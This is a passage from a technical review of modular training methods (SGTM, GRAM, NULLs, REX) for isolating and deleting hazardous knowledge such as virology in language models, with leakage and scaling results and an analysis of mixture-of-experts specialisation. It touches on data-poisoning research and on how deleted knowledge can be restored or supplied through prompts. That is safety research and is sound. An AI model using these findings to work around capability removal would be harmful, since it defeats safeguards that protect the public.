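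The figures may also be somewhat too low, because deleting a module can make a model give absurdly low probabilities to the relevant tokens, which raises the loss without removing any knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by training one adjustable number for each token in the vocabulary. They omitted the correction when measuring leakage, to keep the comparison between model sizes simple. On the other hand, the measure counts any knowledge of Spanish that the core gained from labelled stories through the embeddings, but divides only by the unlabelled tokens, which makes leakage look larger.

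### Gradients as evidence of absorption

If absorption explains the low leakage, unlabelled Spanish stories should mostly update the module. Shilov and colleagues checked this in a model that they had trained with complete labels. They ran new stories through it with all the masks off and computed the relative size of the update

|∇θ| / |θ|

separately for the module and the core. Dividing by the size of the parameters allows for the module being much smaller. Spanish stories produced larger relative updates in the module than in the core, and English stories did the opposite. The module also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English.

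The evidence from the core is weaker. Its updates from Spanish stories were almost as large as those from English ones. If the size of an update determined how much the core learned, unlabelled Spanish should have taught it a lot of Spanish, but the leakage figures suggest that it didn't. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the direction of the updates probably matters as well as their size. Spanish stories may, for example, mainly teach the core things that are useful in both languages. The two sets of stories are translations of each other, with the same characters and plots, which makes this explanation plausible, but gradient sizes alone cannot confirm it.

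Relative update sizes also don't account for the core being larger. The module has one in 32 of the attention heads and neurons, so if its weights are typically about as large as the core's, the norm |θ| is more than five times larger for the core. Equal relative updates would then change the core more than five times as much. The measurement also comes from a finished model whose module had already learned Spanish. Early in training, the module has learned nothing yet and can't absorb unlabelled examples, so some Spanish may reach the core.

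The leakage measurement is therefore better evidence for absorption than the gradients are. An ordinary model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens, but the ablated SGTM model ended up as if it had trained on fewer than one million.

### Biology in Wikipedia

Subjects have less clear boundaries than languages do. Shilov and colleagues also trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. A classifier gave each article one topic, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. An article on medicine could contain plenty of biology without being labelled as biology, so the labels had natural errors. The module again had one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each MLP.

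They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. To make the losses easier to interpret, they trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve of the form

loss = α · C^(−β)

where C is the amount of computation used in training and α and β are constants. The curve converts any loss into the compute that an ordinary model would need to reach it. A "compute penalty" of 38% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less compute than the full training run.

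After ablation, SGTM had a penalty of 99% on biology, compared with 95% and 96% for the two filters. Its penalty on general subjects such as history and geography was 5% or 6% (the paper's detailed results and introduction differ). The filters improved general knowledge because the same total compute went to the remaining articles.

Absorption would predict that SGTM removes more biology than a filter, since the module can take in biology from articles that the filters leave in the training data. But the module also seems to have absorbed some of the neighbouring subjects. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, the penalty was 38% for SGTM and only 7% for the weak filter, even though both models trained on those articles. The strict filter, which removed them, had a penalty of 67%. The developers count SGTM's intermediate result as a success because it keeps more of these subjects than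 strict filtering does. A hospital that wanted a model without advanced virology might still find that too much medicine to lose.

Even with the module on, the model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the module as well as delete it. Labelled biology articles could train only a small module, which never became very good at the subject. Little biology remained after ablation partly because the network had not learned much of it to begin with.

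A looser version gave the module 256 neurons per MLP and let biology articles update the down-projections and the embeddings. Its penalty on biology was 30% before ablation and 88% after. Compared with the strict version, the full model was much better at biology and the ablated model was somewhat better, so the improvement came with more leakage. Shilov and colleagues changed several settings at once, so it is hard to say how much the module's size contributed. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* warns that a module with too little room will force a network to store some of the knowledge elsewhere. Under SGTM's strict mask, labelled data cannot cause this, but unlabelled data can, because the core learns from whatever error the module leaves.

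### When every source can update the core

NULLs have a much more open boundary. In the model that Ghosal and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, each of about 6 million articles was a separate source, and every article updated the attention layers and the shared neurons. The only barrier was a mask on activations. In each MLP, a random number generator seeded with the article's title selected 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. Only those 100 neurons and 500 shared ones were active for that article.

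With these numbers, each neuron in the pool is active for about 75,000 articles, and two articles share on average slightly more than one of their 100 neurons. An article's module is therefore a particular combination of neurons, which is how a model with 1 billion parameters can have 6 million modules. If each article had its own neurons, the model would have to grow with every article.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the separation with fill-in-the-blank questions about facts from the articles. They scored each answer with a truth ratio:

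truth ratio = (probability of the correct answer) / (average probability of plausible wrong answers)

with an adjustment for the length of the answers. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact. To remove an article, they switched off its neurons and switched on those of the most similar other article. They then compared the result with a model that they had retrained without the article.

After removal, the truth ratio fell to near zero for most facts that appeared in only one article and hardly changed for facts that appeared in several. Some single-article facts survived, but the retrained model could answer most of these too. For every kind of fact, the average truth ratio was close to the retrained model's. Two standard methods that fine-tune a finished model to forget an article did much worse, because they damaged the facts that article shared with others about as fast as the facts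 they were supposed to remove.

In the Harry Potter experiment, the model with the books' neurons switched off had the same loss on the books as a model trained without them. Ghosal and colleagues also searched for adversarial prompts, which are strings of tokens that an algorithm optimises to make a model reproduce a given text. The search had about as little success as it did on the model trained without the books. This is stronger evidence than the loss alone, because a model can store a text and still predict it badly on ordinary prompts.

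If interference explains these results, leakage should increase when articles have more of their pool neurons in common, because those neurons are then also subject to more interference. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a quarter of Wikipedia by shrinking the pool while keeping the number of active neurons per article constant. As the overlap grew, the model recalled fewer facts with the right neurons on. With those neurons off, the gap between the model and the retrained one widened slightly, which suggests that a little more had leaked into the shared neurons.

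With the overlap held constant, raising the number of neurons per article from 50 to 250 increased the average truth ratio from about 1 to about 5.8 when the right neurons were on, but had no consistent effect on what remained after removal. NULLs achieved this separation without the loss of knowledge seen in SGTM's strict setting. The full model had learned about as many article-specific facts as an ordinary transformer of the same size, and did about as well on four general benchmarks.

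However, the design works only if the developer chooses the right sources before training. To remove virology, they would have to group all the virology articles into one source, much as Ghosal and colleagues grouped the Harry Potter books. Biology articles outside the group would still teach the core some of the same facts. Ghosal and colleagues tested only removals that matched the sources they had defined and left other removals as an open problem.

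### Knowledge that belongs to both sides

All of these models are far smaller than leading systems, including GRAM, which Roland and colleagues trained at up to 5 billion parameters. The SGTM models are too small to give meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, so Shilov and colleagues used loss instead. They checked that the higher loss on biology was spread over many tokens rather than coming from a few extreme ones, but higher loss does not establish that a model can no longer help with a dangerous task. Biology made up nearly 4% of the Wikipedia text, probably more than a dangerous subject would in real training data. A rarer subject would give the module fewer labelled examples to learn from before it could start absorbing unlabelled ones.

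Larger models and better tests would settle some of this, but they would not remove the overlap between target and general knowledge. Cloud and colleagues showed this overlap most clearly with a network that compressed and redrew handwritten digits. The network turned each image into 32 numbers. Digits 0 to 4 could update only the first 16, and digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. To test the separation, Cloud and colleagues trained a new decoder to redraw every digit from the last 16 numbers alone.

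The separation worked when a strong penalty pushed the 32 numbers towards zero. The decoder's average error was 0.32 on digits 0 to 4 and 0.08 on digits 5 to 9. Without the penalty, and with a separate decoder for each group of digits during training, the errors were 0.09 and 0.08, so the last 16 numbers described all ten digits almost equally well even though the mask was the same. Leaked gradients cannot be the whole explanation, since the unmasked network could redraw even digits it had never trained on, evidently because the features that describe a 7 or an 8 also describe most of a 3.

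Cloud and colleagues call such capabilities entangled, and they expect the same difficulty with biological weapons, since general biology includes much of what someone would need to build one. Filtering only the texts about weapons out of the training data might leave a model that can work out the missing information, while filtering out everything relevant would make it useless for biology. They argue that gradient routing could in principle confine a narrower set of capabilities to the module. They accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing may offer a better trade-off. SGTM's loss of medicine and chemistry along with biology is an example of that harm.

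A core that keeps its general biology knowledge can also use new information, so someone could put the missing facts into the prompt and ask the model to reason from them. Data-filtered models have this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share it.

Their measure counts none of this knowledge as leakage, because its baseline is a model trained on all the general data and no target data. If a model can learn how viruses enter cells from the medicine articles, the baseline model will have learned it too. A core could therefore have zero leakage and still contain a great deal of biological knowledge.

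## Does the separation weaken as models grow?

The separation has not weakened as models grow in the experiments so far. Networks of up to 5 billion parameters that were trained with a boundary from the start stay close to data-filtered models of the same size. But after ablation, a larger model is still better at the removed function than a smaller one, because it learns more from general data.

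### Leakage from 8 million to 64 million parameters

Shilov and colleagues repeated their Spanish experiment with models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. They measured leakage by comparing the ablated model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. Larger models leaked less at every share of unlabelled Spanish tested.

The Spanish module stayed at one attention head and 64 neurons per MLP. The MLPs widened from 512 neurons in the smallest model to 2,048 in the largest, so the module's share of the neurons fell from 12.5% to about 3%. This smaller share evidently did not cause more leakage over this range. The module still gained parameters because the larger models had more layers and more connections per neuron.

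Training data also grew about eightfold, which could explain part of the trend. The module cannot absorb unlabelled stories until it has learned some Spanish. If this early phase lasts a similar number of steps in every run, it takes up a smaller share of a longer run. Shilov and colleagues did not vary model size and data separately, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

Leakage is also a proportion, so with eight times as much unlabelled Spanish, it would have to fall to an eighth to keep the total amount leaked constant. The total matters if a small amount of dangerous text is enough to teach a capability. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. They take this as a reason to expect that larger models will need more accurate data filters, and they see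 SGTM's falling leakage as an advantage. They describe their results as a proof of concept, not as direct evidence about models with billions of parameters.

### How GRAM sets its boundary

GRAM provides evidence from much larger models. Every layer has a core MLP and one small module for each restricted subject, with no learned router. The label of each batch and some randomness determine which modules are on during training, and the developer chooses afterwards. Roland and colleagues control the process with three numbers.

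| Setting | What it controls | Children's stories | Dual-use subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary factor | How often training draws on a target dataset, relative to its normal share | 1 | 4 for code, 3 for the rest |
| Auxiliary spread | Probability that a batch of target data also updates the core | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Core robustness | Probability that a batch of general data also switches on and updates one random module | 0.5 | 0.2 |

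Auxiliary spread deliberately lets labelled target data cross the boundary and change the core, with a frequency that ranges from never at zero to every time at one. At one, the module is distinct only because it stays off for most other data.

### The compute ratio

To compare models of different sizes, Roland and colleagues convert each loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data, record its loss throughout, and fit a curve to the results. The compute ratio of another model is

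CR = (steps the ordinary model needs to reach the other model's loss) / (steps in the ordinary model's full run)

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 3.0 after 6,000 steps and 2.8 at the end. If a GRAM model without its virology module has a loss of 3.0 on those papers, its compute ratio is 0.6 (6,000 / 10,000). A lower ratio on removed subjects means better removal, while the aim on all other subjects is a ratio of about 1. A model that beats the ordinary one has a ratio above 1.

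A model that has never seen a virology paper can still score well above zero on this ratio, because much of what an ordinary model learns early in training is general English and the style of scientific papers, and both help it predict virology papers. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model has kept 60% of its virology knowledge. The reference is again a model trained on data with the virology papers filtered out.

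In a model with 26 million parameters trained on children's stories, the average score on removed topics was 0.77 for GRAM and 0.78 for data filtering. One topic was alien encounters, and GRAM was tested on a story opening in which a strange whirring noise wakes a boy before dawn. It continued with a small, glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

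Using the same stories, Roland and colleagues trained separate models with auxiliary spread, which controls how open the boundary is, set at different values from 0 to 1. From the lowest setting to the highest, the score on retained topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04 and the score on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but the score on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. They call this "progressive re-entanglement", but each model kept one setting throughout its training, so the result shows how much the core learns through a wider opening, not that a function moves into the core after training has put it in a module. With the boundary closed, the score of 0.69 on removed topics is lower than with data filtering. This somewhat overstates the boundary's effect, because the model was also worse at general stories, and a weaker model does worse on every topic.

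Setting core robustness too low or too high lowers scores on general stories. When general stories never switched on a module during training, the score on those stories was 0.98 with all modules off and 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never been trained not to interfere. At intermediate values, both scores were about 0.93. When every batch of general stories switched on a module, the score with all modules off fell to 0.79 because the core had come to depend on having a module on. Ghosal and colleagues found the same co-adaptation with gradient masking.

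### Four dual-use subjects in one model

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private codebase. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. Roland and colleagues processed the general papers in the same way as the restricted ones so that the core would learn the format of a scientific paper. Otherwise a module might have appeared to contain knowledge of virology when it mostly contained the layout of citations and section headings.

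GRAM was compared with data filtering and with a method called FT-LoRA. FT-LoRA trains a model on general data alone, freezes it, and then trains a LoRA adapter for each restricted subject on a mixture of general data and data on that subject. The frozen model is a data-filtered model because it never sees data labelled as belonging to a restricted subject.

Roland and colleagues tested five versions of each model, one with no restricted subjects and four with one each. On average, GRAM and FT-LoRA came close to matching data filtering on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. Data filtering needed five full training runs for the five versions, while GRAM and FT-LoRA each needed the compute of one run for all five.

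Roland and colleagues also varied the strength of the modules by multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As the number rose, the score on the module's subject climbed steadily to about 1. The score on general text stayed flat, which suggests that the core did not depend much on the modules. In a sentence about how herpes viruses lie dormant, ablating the virology module raised the loss mainly on specialised words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on ordinary ones. General damage to the model would have raised the loss on ordinary words too, but this is a single sentence that they chose as an illustration.

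GRAM's modules also work together. With all four switched on, its virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, even though training with labelled data had never used all four at once. FT-LoRA did worse on every subject when all its adapters were active. Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference. In models with 100 million parameters, they swapped the module types, giving GRAM LoRA adapters and the fine-tuning method MLP modules. The scores on general, retained and removed data depended on how the models were trained and hardly at all on the kind of module.

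One small comparison suggests that some of the removed knowledge does reach GRAM's core. In models with 200 million parameters, GRAM scored 0.70 on removed subjects and FT-LoRA scored 0.61, although their scores on general text were almost the same (0.94 and 0.95). FT-LoRA's frozen model had never trained on the removed subjects, while GRAM's core had learned from about half of the batches on those subjects. The difference is in the direction a deliberate leak would produce, but each method was run only once, so part of it could be chance.

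### Missing labels and more modules

Data filtering is hard to beat only when the labels are good. In models with 400 million parameters, Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the training data. Filtering and FT-LoRA treated unlabelled text as general data, so their cores learned from any virology it contained. GRAM trained its core and all four modules on every unlabelled batch. After ablation, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects, compared with 0.85 for both other methods, so it removed much more of that knowledge. On general text it scored 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 for filtering with partly labelled data.

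GRAM's modules kept their specialisation even though it had no mask for half of its training, when every module was on for large amounts of general text. Interference could have done little to protect the modules under these conditions. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption, but have not tested that explanation directly. The labelled batches also kept restoring the boundary throughout training, which would not happen if a company later post-trained the model without labels.

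To get this result, Roland and colleagues also had to shrink each module from about 10% of the size of an ordinary model's MLP, as in the main experiment, to 1.25%, with the core at 95%. Larger modules may have learned too much general processing during the unlabelled batches. The missing labels were also unrelated to what the text said. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of virology, such as papers that use unusual terms, and a module trained on few labelled examples of that kind might absorb it poorly. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors among their questions for future work.

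Adding more modules made removal slightly less effective. Using children's stories again, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20. Scores stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and about 0.9 on retained topics, but scores on removed topics rose modestly, staying between 0.65 and 0.74. The researchers attribute this rise to each module having less data to learn from. The removable topics together always made up 20% of the training data, so each topic's share fell from 5% to 1%.

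The change in topics may also have contributed to the rise. The 20-module average includes 16 topics that the 4-module average does not, and some of these may be easier to predict from general stories. Comparing each GRAM model with data-filtered models for the same topics would show how much of the rise was leakage.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

For the scaling experiment, Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes. They gave each model about 20 tokens of general data per parameter, which is roughly the compute-optimal amount. Data on the four restricted subjects added another 1% at every size. GRAM's modules grew with the rest of the network, from 0.6 million parameters each in the smallest model to 351 million in the largest, so each stayed at roughly a tenth of the size of the core MLP. These runs therefore do not test whether a module of fixed size is enough as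 the core grows.

All scores are for the version that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects. GRAM and FT-LoRA stayed close to a data-filtered model at every size. The compute ratio on the removed subjects fell for all three methods as the models grew, and Roland and colleagues conclude that "capability isolation improves with scale".

The smaller sizes had three runs each, but the two largest, 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, had only one each, so there is no estimate of how much their scores would vary between runs.

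The largest GRAM model also did suspiciously well on virology, the subject it kept. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they combined batches. Large models are usually trained by adding up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM runs, all the batches in an update had the same label and the same rule for which parts to train. At 5 billion parameters, an update could mix different kinds of batch, with each module still learning only from the batches meant for it. The earlier scheme had held back the modules' learning, so Roland and colleagues had sampled the target data three or four times as often to compensate. They kept this setting at 5 billion parameters, though it was no longer needed.

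The ordinary models used the newer scheme at every size. Because the earlier scheme's disadvantage grows with model size, it could make larger GRAM models score lower on removed subjects, falsely suggesting that removal improves with scale. In a test at 200 million parameters, switching to the newer scheme raised GRAM's score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed its score on removed subjects, from 0.70 to 0.69. This makes a false trend unlikely but does not rule it out, since the test had only one run for each scheme.

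### Relative and absolute removal

The compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, so it can improve even while the removed capability grows. Suppose a small ordinary model has a loss of 3.5 on cybersecurity papers and a small filtered model has a loss of 3.7. For a large pair, the losses are 2.5 and 3.0. The gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.5, which looks like better removal, but the large filtered model predicts cybersecurity papers much better than the small model that trained on them. These numbers are invented, but Roland and colleagues say the same thing happens in their experiments, where bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

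The data-filtered models have no boundary but show the same downward trend, so the falling ratio cannot be evidence that a boundary gets stronger with size. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do without the restricted papers. A larger model has already learned more of this, so a greater share of its progress depends on specialised text. The amounts of data fit this explanation. The smallest ordinary model had only about 2.4 million tokens of each restricted subject to learn from, compared with about 250 million for the largest, so removing a subject would make little difference to the smallest model.

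Comparing GRAM with the filtered model at each size is the important test of the boundary, and the difference between them stayed small up to 5 billion parameters. Isolation is more accurately described as keeping pace with data filtering than as improving with scale. This is still encouraging, since a growing leak would have widened the difference.

The falling leakage in SGTM is in one respect better evidence that a boundary tightens as models grow, because its reference models train on all the general data. What a model learns from general text therefore cannot produce the trend. But the largest model in that experiment was only slightly bigger than the smallest GRAM model.

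Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can do in absolute terms. A core that knows enough to help a user make a pathogen is dangerous even if an unfiltered model would have helped more. A larger core could become dangerous through what it learned from general science alone, even as its compute ratio fell. GRAM's scores, like SGTM's, measure only text prediction, so they can't show whether this has happened. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether their trends continue at the scale of leading models, and Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

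### Boundaries added to larger models

The experiments with larger networks add the boundary after pretraining. Ward and colleagues used models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. They froze the pretrained weights and trained only small adapters, so most of the network could not learn the unwanted behaviour. NULLs have their separation from the start of training, but Ghosal and colleagues trained their Wikipedia model at only one size, 1 billion parameters, so we can't tell from it how the separation changes with size.

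*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* reports less favourable results for larger models. Its method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into new experts added to finished mixture-of-experts models. The researchers tested it on three models, including Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 35 billion. They added eight experts to each layer, starting from copies of the existing experts that were used more for hazardous text than for general text. They weakened the originals, then trained the model with gradient masks.

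The router learned to use the new experts, giving them between 65% and 76% of the weight it assigns to experts on hazardous biology text. But deleting them left much of the hazardous knowledge in place, as shown by scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Original | New experts deleted | Deleted, then cleaned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% |
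| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% |

The deletion reduced the models' original margin above guessing by only 16% to 35%. The rest of the drop came from then applying RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes the remaining weights to push the network's activations on hazardous text in a random direction.

When the researchers put the new experts back into the cleaned-up Qwen3.5, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. They conclude that the knowledge is stored in those experts. The experts can supply it, but the model scored 62.9% before the clean-up, so much of the knowledge was also available elsewhere. A module can therefore be enough to restore a function without being the only place that holds it.

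The researchers' explanation is that a gradient mask stops the original experts from learning more hazardous biology but does not remove what they already know. They hoped this knowledge would fade as the original experts trained on general text, and some of it did. Attention and the other shared parts were frozen during this stage, so any hazardous knowledge they held could not fade. After deletion, Intern-S2 scored 68.4% with the gradient mask alone, and adding rules for routing text reduced this only to 64.3%.

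REX differs from GRAM in architecture and test as well as size, so comparing them cannot show that boundaries fail in larger models. Timing seems a more likely cause than size, because GRAM starts with an untrained core, while REX starts with one already trained on the subject. A developer with a finished model therefore cannot rely on GRAM's scaling results, even if they hold well beyond 5 billion parameters.

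## Do the experts of sparse models hold separate functions?

Experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models specialise, but deleting a few of them would not remove a model's ability in a subject. An expert's specialty is usually narrow, such as closing the brackets in a formula, and the neurons that matter for medicine or code are spread across many experts that also serve other subjects. Stricter rules for the router can produce groups of experts that handle a subject almost as well as the whole model. There is much less evidence on whether the remaining experts lack ability in that subject.

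### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

The router that picks the experts for each token in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer is usually a single matrix R. Multiplying R by the token's hidden state x (the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer) gives one score per expert. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights pᵢ that add up to 1. Under top-k routing, only the k experts with the largest weights run, and the output of the layer is

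y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x) + Σ Sⱼ(x)

The first sum covers the k experts the router picked. The second covers shared experts, which run on every token. Some models have no shared experts, and some rescale the k weights so that they add up to 1 again.

EMO, the model from Wang and colleagues, has 127 routed experts and one shared expert in each layer, with eight experts active per token. It uses about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters for each token. Developers use MoE layers mainly because they let a model store more without increasing the computation per token, and any separation of functions between experts is at most a side effect.

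Each routed expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it, so the router shapes what the expert learns. What the expert has learned then affects which tokens the router should send it next. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) reports that the weights of routers and their experts become geometrically coupled. Training each expert only on the tokens routed to it resembles gradient routing, except that no label decides which expert a token goes to. The router also makes a new choice for every token in every layer, so a page about viruses can pass through most of a model's experts.

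### Even use as a pressure against specialisation

Without load balancing, experts with a small early lead can end up with most of the tokens. When Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, trained models with nothing to counter this, the router ended up using only some of the experts. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, which training minimises along with the prediction error:

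L = α n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here n is the number of routed experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight that the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the loss. Suppose there are four experts, one is active per token, and α is 1. With even use, every f and P is 1/4 and the loss is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If one expert gets every token and all the router's weight, the loss is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. Training lowers the loss by shifting weight from busy experts to idle ones.

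Load balancing makes a dedicated virology expert unlikely. With 127 routed experts and eight active, even use means each expert handles about 6% of all tokens. In GRAM's main experiment, the virology data had about 0.25% as many tokens as the general data. An expert that received all of the virology text and nothing else would have about 4% of its normal load, and the load-balancing loss would push the router to send it other text. A single expert for basic grammar would receive far more than its share of tokens, so several experts would have to learn grammar.

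Developers can also balance the load without an extra loss term by adding a small bias to the scores of idle experts. But this method still aims for even use, so a virology expert would count as underused.

The number of documents in the balancing calculation matters too. If the loss covers only a few documents at a time, the router has to spread the tokens of each one over many experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analysed a related effect in a simplified model. They write each hidden state in a batch as

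h = μ + ξ

where μ is the part that all the tokens share and ξ is what distinguishes one token from another. They prove that the balancing loss is close to its minimum only if Rμ adds nearly the same number to every expert's score. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the softmax weights nor the top k, so the router in effect ignores μ.

If a small batch is mostly medical text, medicine is part of μ, and balancing trains the router to ignore it. This may explain an earlier finding that models balanced over small batches use the same experts whatever the topic. The proof assumes small scores and leaves out the prediction loss, so real routers should show the effect only partly. The router in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, suppressed the shared direction in deeper layers, but the router in Trinity-Mini, which was balanced without such a loss,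 did not. The two models also used different optimisers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss.

### Mixed experts and duplicate experts

*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) identified two obstacles to specialisation in the MoE models of its time. With only 8 or 16 experts per layer, each expert had to cover a mixture of unrelated knowledge. Tokens that went to different experts also often needed the same knowledge, so several experts learned it separately. The paper proposed dividing the experts into smaller ones and adding shared experts for the common knowledge. Many later models adopted both ideas. Qwen3-Next, for example, has 512 routed experts and one shared expert in each layer.

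*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical argument for shared experts. It treats a router as a rule that divides the possible inputs into regions and combines the experts differently in each. Without a shared expert, every routed expert has to learn the structure common to all regions as well as the structure of its own. A shared expert can learn the common structure once, which leaves the routed experts a simpler problem. The theory does not imply that the regions match topics people would recognize, such as virology. A good division puts each input where some expert predicts well, and that could depend on punctuation as easily as on topic.

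Duplication among experts seems to arise mostly early in training. Omi and colleagues compared the outputs of every pair of experts on the same tokens, using a similarity score that is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Their larger model had 3.1 billion parameters and 32 experts per layer. Under the standard balancing loss, similarity between experts rose fastest at the start of training. Hidden states change quickly then, and the router's weights are nearly even, so a small change in a token's hidden state can send it to a different expert. As a result, several experts learn from similar tokens. Similarity then rose more slowly for most of training, so later training did not undo the duplication.

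Omi and colleagues then replaced the balancing loss with a penalty that makes the router give similar scores to similar tokens. The new model reached the same prediction loss with about 36% fewer tokens. In the layer where the experts were least alike, their average similarity was 0.003, compared with 0.024 under the standard loss. Both numbers are close to zero, so the experts in that layer were far from copies of each other. But this similarity measure averages over all tokens, so two experts could store the same few facts about viruses without raising it noticeably.

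Training experts to have different weights does not necessarily make them behave differently. *Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (2026) added a penalty on overlap between the experts' weights. The overlap between their activations was 0.57 without the penalty and 0.58 with it. Golechha and colleagues found a similar result for the connections between groups of neurons.

Shared experts make removing a function difficult in a different way. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 13 public MoE models. They counted an expert as "key" to a task if it contained neurons that contributed strongly to the answer in at least 60% of the examples. In five models with shared experts, the shared experts made up between 7% and 57% of the key experts for a set of school mathematics problems. They made up between 49% and 91% of the experts that were key to all three of mathematics,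 programming and general knowledge.

This is partly a consequence of the design, because a shared expert runs on every token and has more opportunities to qualify. Still, it makes a shared expert more like the core of a modular network than like a module. A shared expert can learn from every document on virology, and deleting routed experts would leave that knowledge in place. In gpt-oss, which has no shared experts, Ying and colleagues found the work spread thinly over many experts, which they attribute to load balancing.

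Even routed experts can become generalists. Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Specialization*, analysed three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects. In every subject, a small group of routed experts, which they call the "standing committee", received most of the routing weight, even in models that also had shared experts. The committee mainly handled syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less used experts handled knowledge of particular subjects. So a subject might have some experts of its own and still depend on the committee for much of its processing.

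Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, could examine mixing more directly because they chose the features. They trained small networks, each with ten experts of ten dimensions, to compress and reconstruct a list of 100 independent features. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. This overlap makes it hard to read or remove one feature without affecting others. Among 1,000 experts from 100 such networks, 461 represented no feature cleanly, 387 represented one, and 152 represented two or more.

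When the researchers set up the router to start each expert with its own features, the number of experts with no clean feature fell to 335. Starting assignments therefore help, but in smaller networks each expert kept only the most important of its assigned features clean. If language models behave the same way, a rare subject such as virology would be among the last to get a clean representation. Chaudhari and colleagues also found less superposition in these networks than in dense ones with the same number of parameters, because features in different experts cannot interfere with each other. An MoE layer can therefore have less superposition than an ordinary MLP even when most of its experts still mix features.

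### What experts specialise in

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether experts in language models specialise in subjects or in surface features such as punctuation. Three papers from 2026 give answers that seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick studied which experts the router selects. Because the router is a matrix, two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. They make this precise with a bound:

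‖Rh₁ − Rh₂‖ ≤ c ‖h₁ − h₂‖ + a small remainder

The left side is the difference between the two sets of scores. The distance on the right is measured only along the main directions in which hidden states vary, and c measures how strongly the router responds to those directions. The bound is only an upper limit, so tokens with different hidden states can get different experts or the same ones, and both happened in the five models they tested. They argue that specialisation comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, and that the router only reflects that arrangement.

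This predicts some specialisation by subject, since mathematical text and ordinary web text tend to have different hidden states. The models did use more similar experts within each kind of text than across the two kinds, but the pattern did not hold in finer comparisons. The researchers took solutions to 30 competition problems, written by many reasoning models, and recorded which experts of three MoE models processed each solution. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same share as one model's solutions to different problems. Differences in how the models write therefore affected the choice of experts about as much as the mathematics did.

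Expert use can also change while a model is answering. The later layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read an exam question as to read a passage on the history of Wimbledon, but the patterns diverged once the model began to answer the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers. The loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but it rose substantially when they included the model's answers. Testing the pruned model only on prompts would therefore have understated how much the other 20 experts mattered.

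Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more optimistic about understanding individual experts. They tested how well a single neuron could indicate whether a token had some property, such as being a verb or part of a formula. Across 12 models and 58 properties, one neuron was often enough in an MoE expert, whereas dense models usually needed several. Part of this advantage may come from the router, because each expert was tested only on tokens the router had sent to it. The number of parameters is a less likely explanation, since OLMoE did better than a dense model with the same total of 7 billion parameters.

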